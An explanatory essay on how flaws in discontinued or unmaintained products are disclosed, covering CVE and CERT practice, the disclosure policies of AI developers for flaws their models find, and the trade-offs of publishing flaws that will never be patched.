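The CVE programme still assigns numbers to flaws in unsupported products. It has a tag, "unsupported when assigned", for flaws whose affected versions had all lost support by the time someone requested the number, so readers know not to expect a patch. A flaw that also affects a supported version doesn't qualify, even if users of the older versions will never get a fix. Someone also has to request a number, and many of the D-Link flaws had none.

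A finder who gets no answer can turn to a coordination centre, which passes reports between finders and makers. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has a long-standing policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CISA's policy lets it publish after 45 days if a maker doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule. These centres can look for other affected makers and tell owners how to reduce the risk, but they usually can't repair a product whose source code is secret.

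AI developers mostly write their disclosure policies for flaws that somebody can still fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* contains no separate rule for unmaintained software. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic aims to contact a coordinator after 15 days and publish at the normal deadline. A serious flaw in an abandoned program could therefore become public after 30 days.

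The policy is less clear about how much Anthropic would publish. When a patch exists, the company generally holds back full technical details for another 30 days so users can install it. If no patch ever comes, this wait never starts, and the policy sets no other rule for the details. Anthropic can change its deadlines in "extenuating circumstances", which might cover an abandoned product. For closed-source software, the policy applies only where Anthropic is authorised to do the research, and authorisation could be hard to get if the maker no longer exists.

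OpenAI's policy for disclosing flaws it finds in other people's software, introduced in *Scaling security with responsible disclosure* (2025), leaves the timing open-ended by default. This avoids publishing a flaw just because a date has passed, but owners of a retired product have no assurance that they will ever hear about the flaw.

Software without a maintainer can still get a patch. The EDK II flaw was in a networking package that had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). In February 2026 the project had ranked this package as the most urgent of its unmaintained packages. Anthropic's model wrote a fix, tests for it and versions for older releases, and the company's researchers checked them before sending the fix to the project. Google and Anthropic coordinated through Akrites, an organisation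 set up in 2026 with the Linux Foundation, according to 商傳媒's *Anthropic 未發布 AI 抓出伺服器 18 年重大漏洞* (2026).

Even so, the flaw became public only on 22 October, at least 144 days after Google found it. At the start of December, server makers were still releasing the repaired firmware one model at a time. The repair was possible because the code was open and other people still ran the wider project. An outsider can't easily fix the firmware of a router like the DSL-2640B, and even a finished patch would need some way to reach the owners.

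### What researchers publish and hold back

Anthropic publishes counts of its findings long before it publishes the details. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, or 12% of the total. More than a quarter of the reports had not been acknowledged, although some were only days old. If so many reports to open-source projects go unanswered, someone who finds a flaw in a discontinued product shouldn't expect much response from its former maker.

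Many findings go unreported. Outside security companies had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of these on to maintainers. It sent maintainers another 3,225 reports directly, without that outside check. Some of the confirmed flaws had already been reported by other people, but Anthropic says it also has a backlog because it can't process findings quickly enough. A company can therefore build up a large private store of unpatched flaws even when it intends to disclose them.

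To stay accountable for findings that it can't yet publish, Anthropic lists a hash for each one, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Outsiders can't reconstruct the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the details haven't changed.

The security company VulnCheck questioned whether Anthropic would meet its deadlines. Nearly three weeks after the list first appeared, ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and 168 more were due to reach it within 30 days. VulnCheck also thought parts of the policy contradicted each other. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue. It gave their maintainers another 30 days and said it would then publish the reports. The reports will indicate how much detail Anthropic releases when there is no patch.

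Anthropic also restricts who can use its strongest models to look for flaws. In October it combined two access programmes into one system with three levels, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Companies in one of these programmes, Project Glasswing, had agreed to keep their findings confidential, at their own request according to Tech Brew. Anthropic later let them share findings with outsiders. Financial regulators had privately pressed for this, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

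Wider sharing helps organisations that can patch or defend their systems. It does much less for someone with a discontinued camera at home.

Benchmark designers have a different reason to hold back material, which is to keep future models from learning the answers. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built CWE-bench from 250 tasks, each with flaws that they planted in a real open-source program. They published 100 of the tasks, with reference solutions and the records of 4,400 attempts by AI agents, and kept the other 150 private. The planted flaws exist only in the test copies, so publishing them endangers nobody, but the records might include real flaws that the agents noticed.

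The 11 agents ranked similarly on the public and private tasks, with a correlation of 0.82, so outsiders can check much of the work without seeing the private tasks. Keeping tasks private would be less useful in a benchmark of old, known flaws, because models can learn about those flaws from public records.

Disclosure of flaws in retired products ranges from cautious to completely open. Forescout reported most of the new flaws it found to vendors and maintainers. Trail of Bits published full exploit code, technical write-ups and videos for the two discontinued devices it broke into for the Junkyard contest.

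### Should researchers publish flaws that nobody will patch?

Trail of Bits favours openness. It hopes its work will prompt people to check whether their devices still get updates and to look up a maker's support period before buying. It also values old devices as a way for researchers to learn. Similarly, under the CERT Coordination Center's 45-day rule, a missing patch does not justify indefinite secrecy.

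In the post introducing Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched and that it would be "irresponsible" to release details about them. Chris Betz of Microsoft made a similar argument in 2015, when Google published a Windows flaw at the end of its 90-day deadline, shortly before Microsoft's patch was due. He thought Google had put customers at risk by refusing to wait.

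Anthropic and Microsoft were waiting for patches, so neither was arguing for permanent secrecy. But their concern applies even more strongly to a retired product, whose owners may never get a fix.

The best argument against keeping a flaw secret is that the secret may not last as long as the product does. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that someone else finds a particular flaw. The flaw then has a 73% chance of staying secret for three months, which may be long enough for a maker to write a patch, but only about a 0.2% chance of staying secret for five years while people go on using an abandoned router. Owners would then face an attack without having been warned.

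But if the monthly chance is 1%, the flaw has a 55% chance of staying secret for five years. Secrecy is therefore more reasonable for an obscure product than for a popular one that many people are examining. Nobody knows the real rates for retired products, and they are probably rising as AI systems improve.

This argument is stronger for warning owners than for publishing exploit code. A finder can announce that a product has a serious flaw, that no patch is coming, and that owners should replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

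Even a short warning can help attackers, though. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 reproduced far more flaws when it had a short description of each one. A warning that names only the product would reveal less than those descriptions did, but attackers would still know which product to search with their AI systems. Patches can also help attackers, who can study one to find other device models with the same flaw, much as researchers did when they examined D-Link's discontinued models.

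The defenders who can best use the full details are mostly makers of related products and companies that filter network traffic. A finder can send them the details privately, but such arrangements can fail, as the early leak of the PHP flaws showed.
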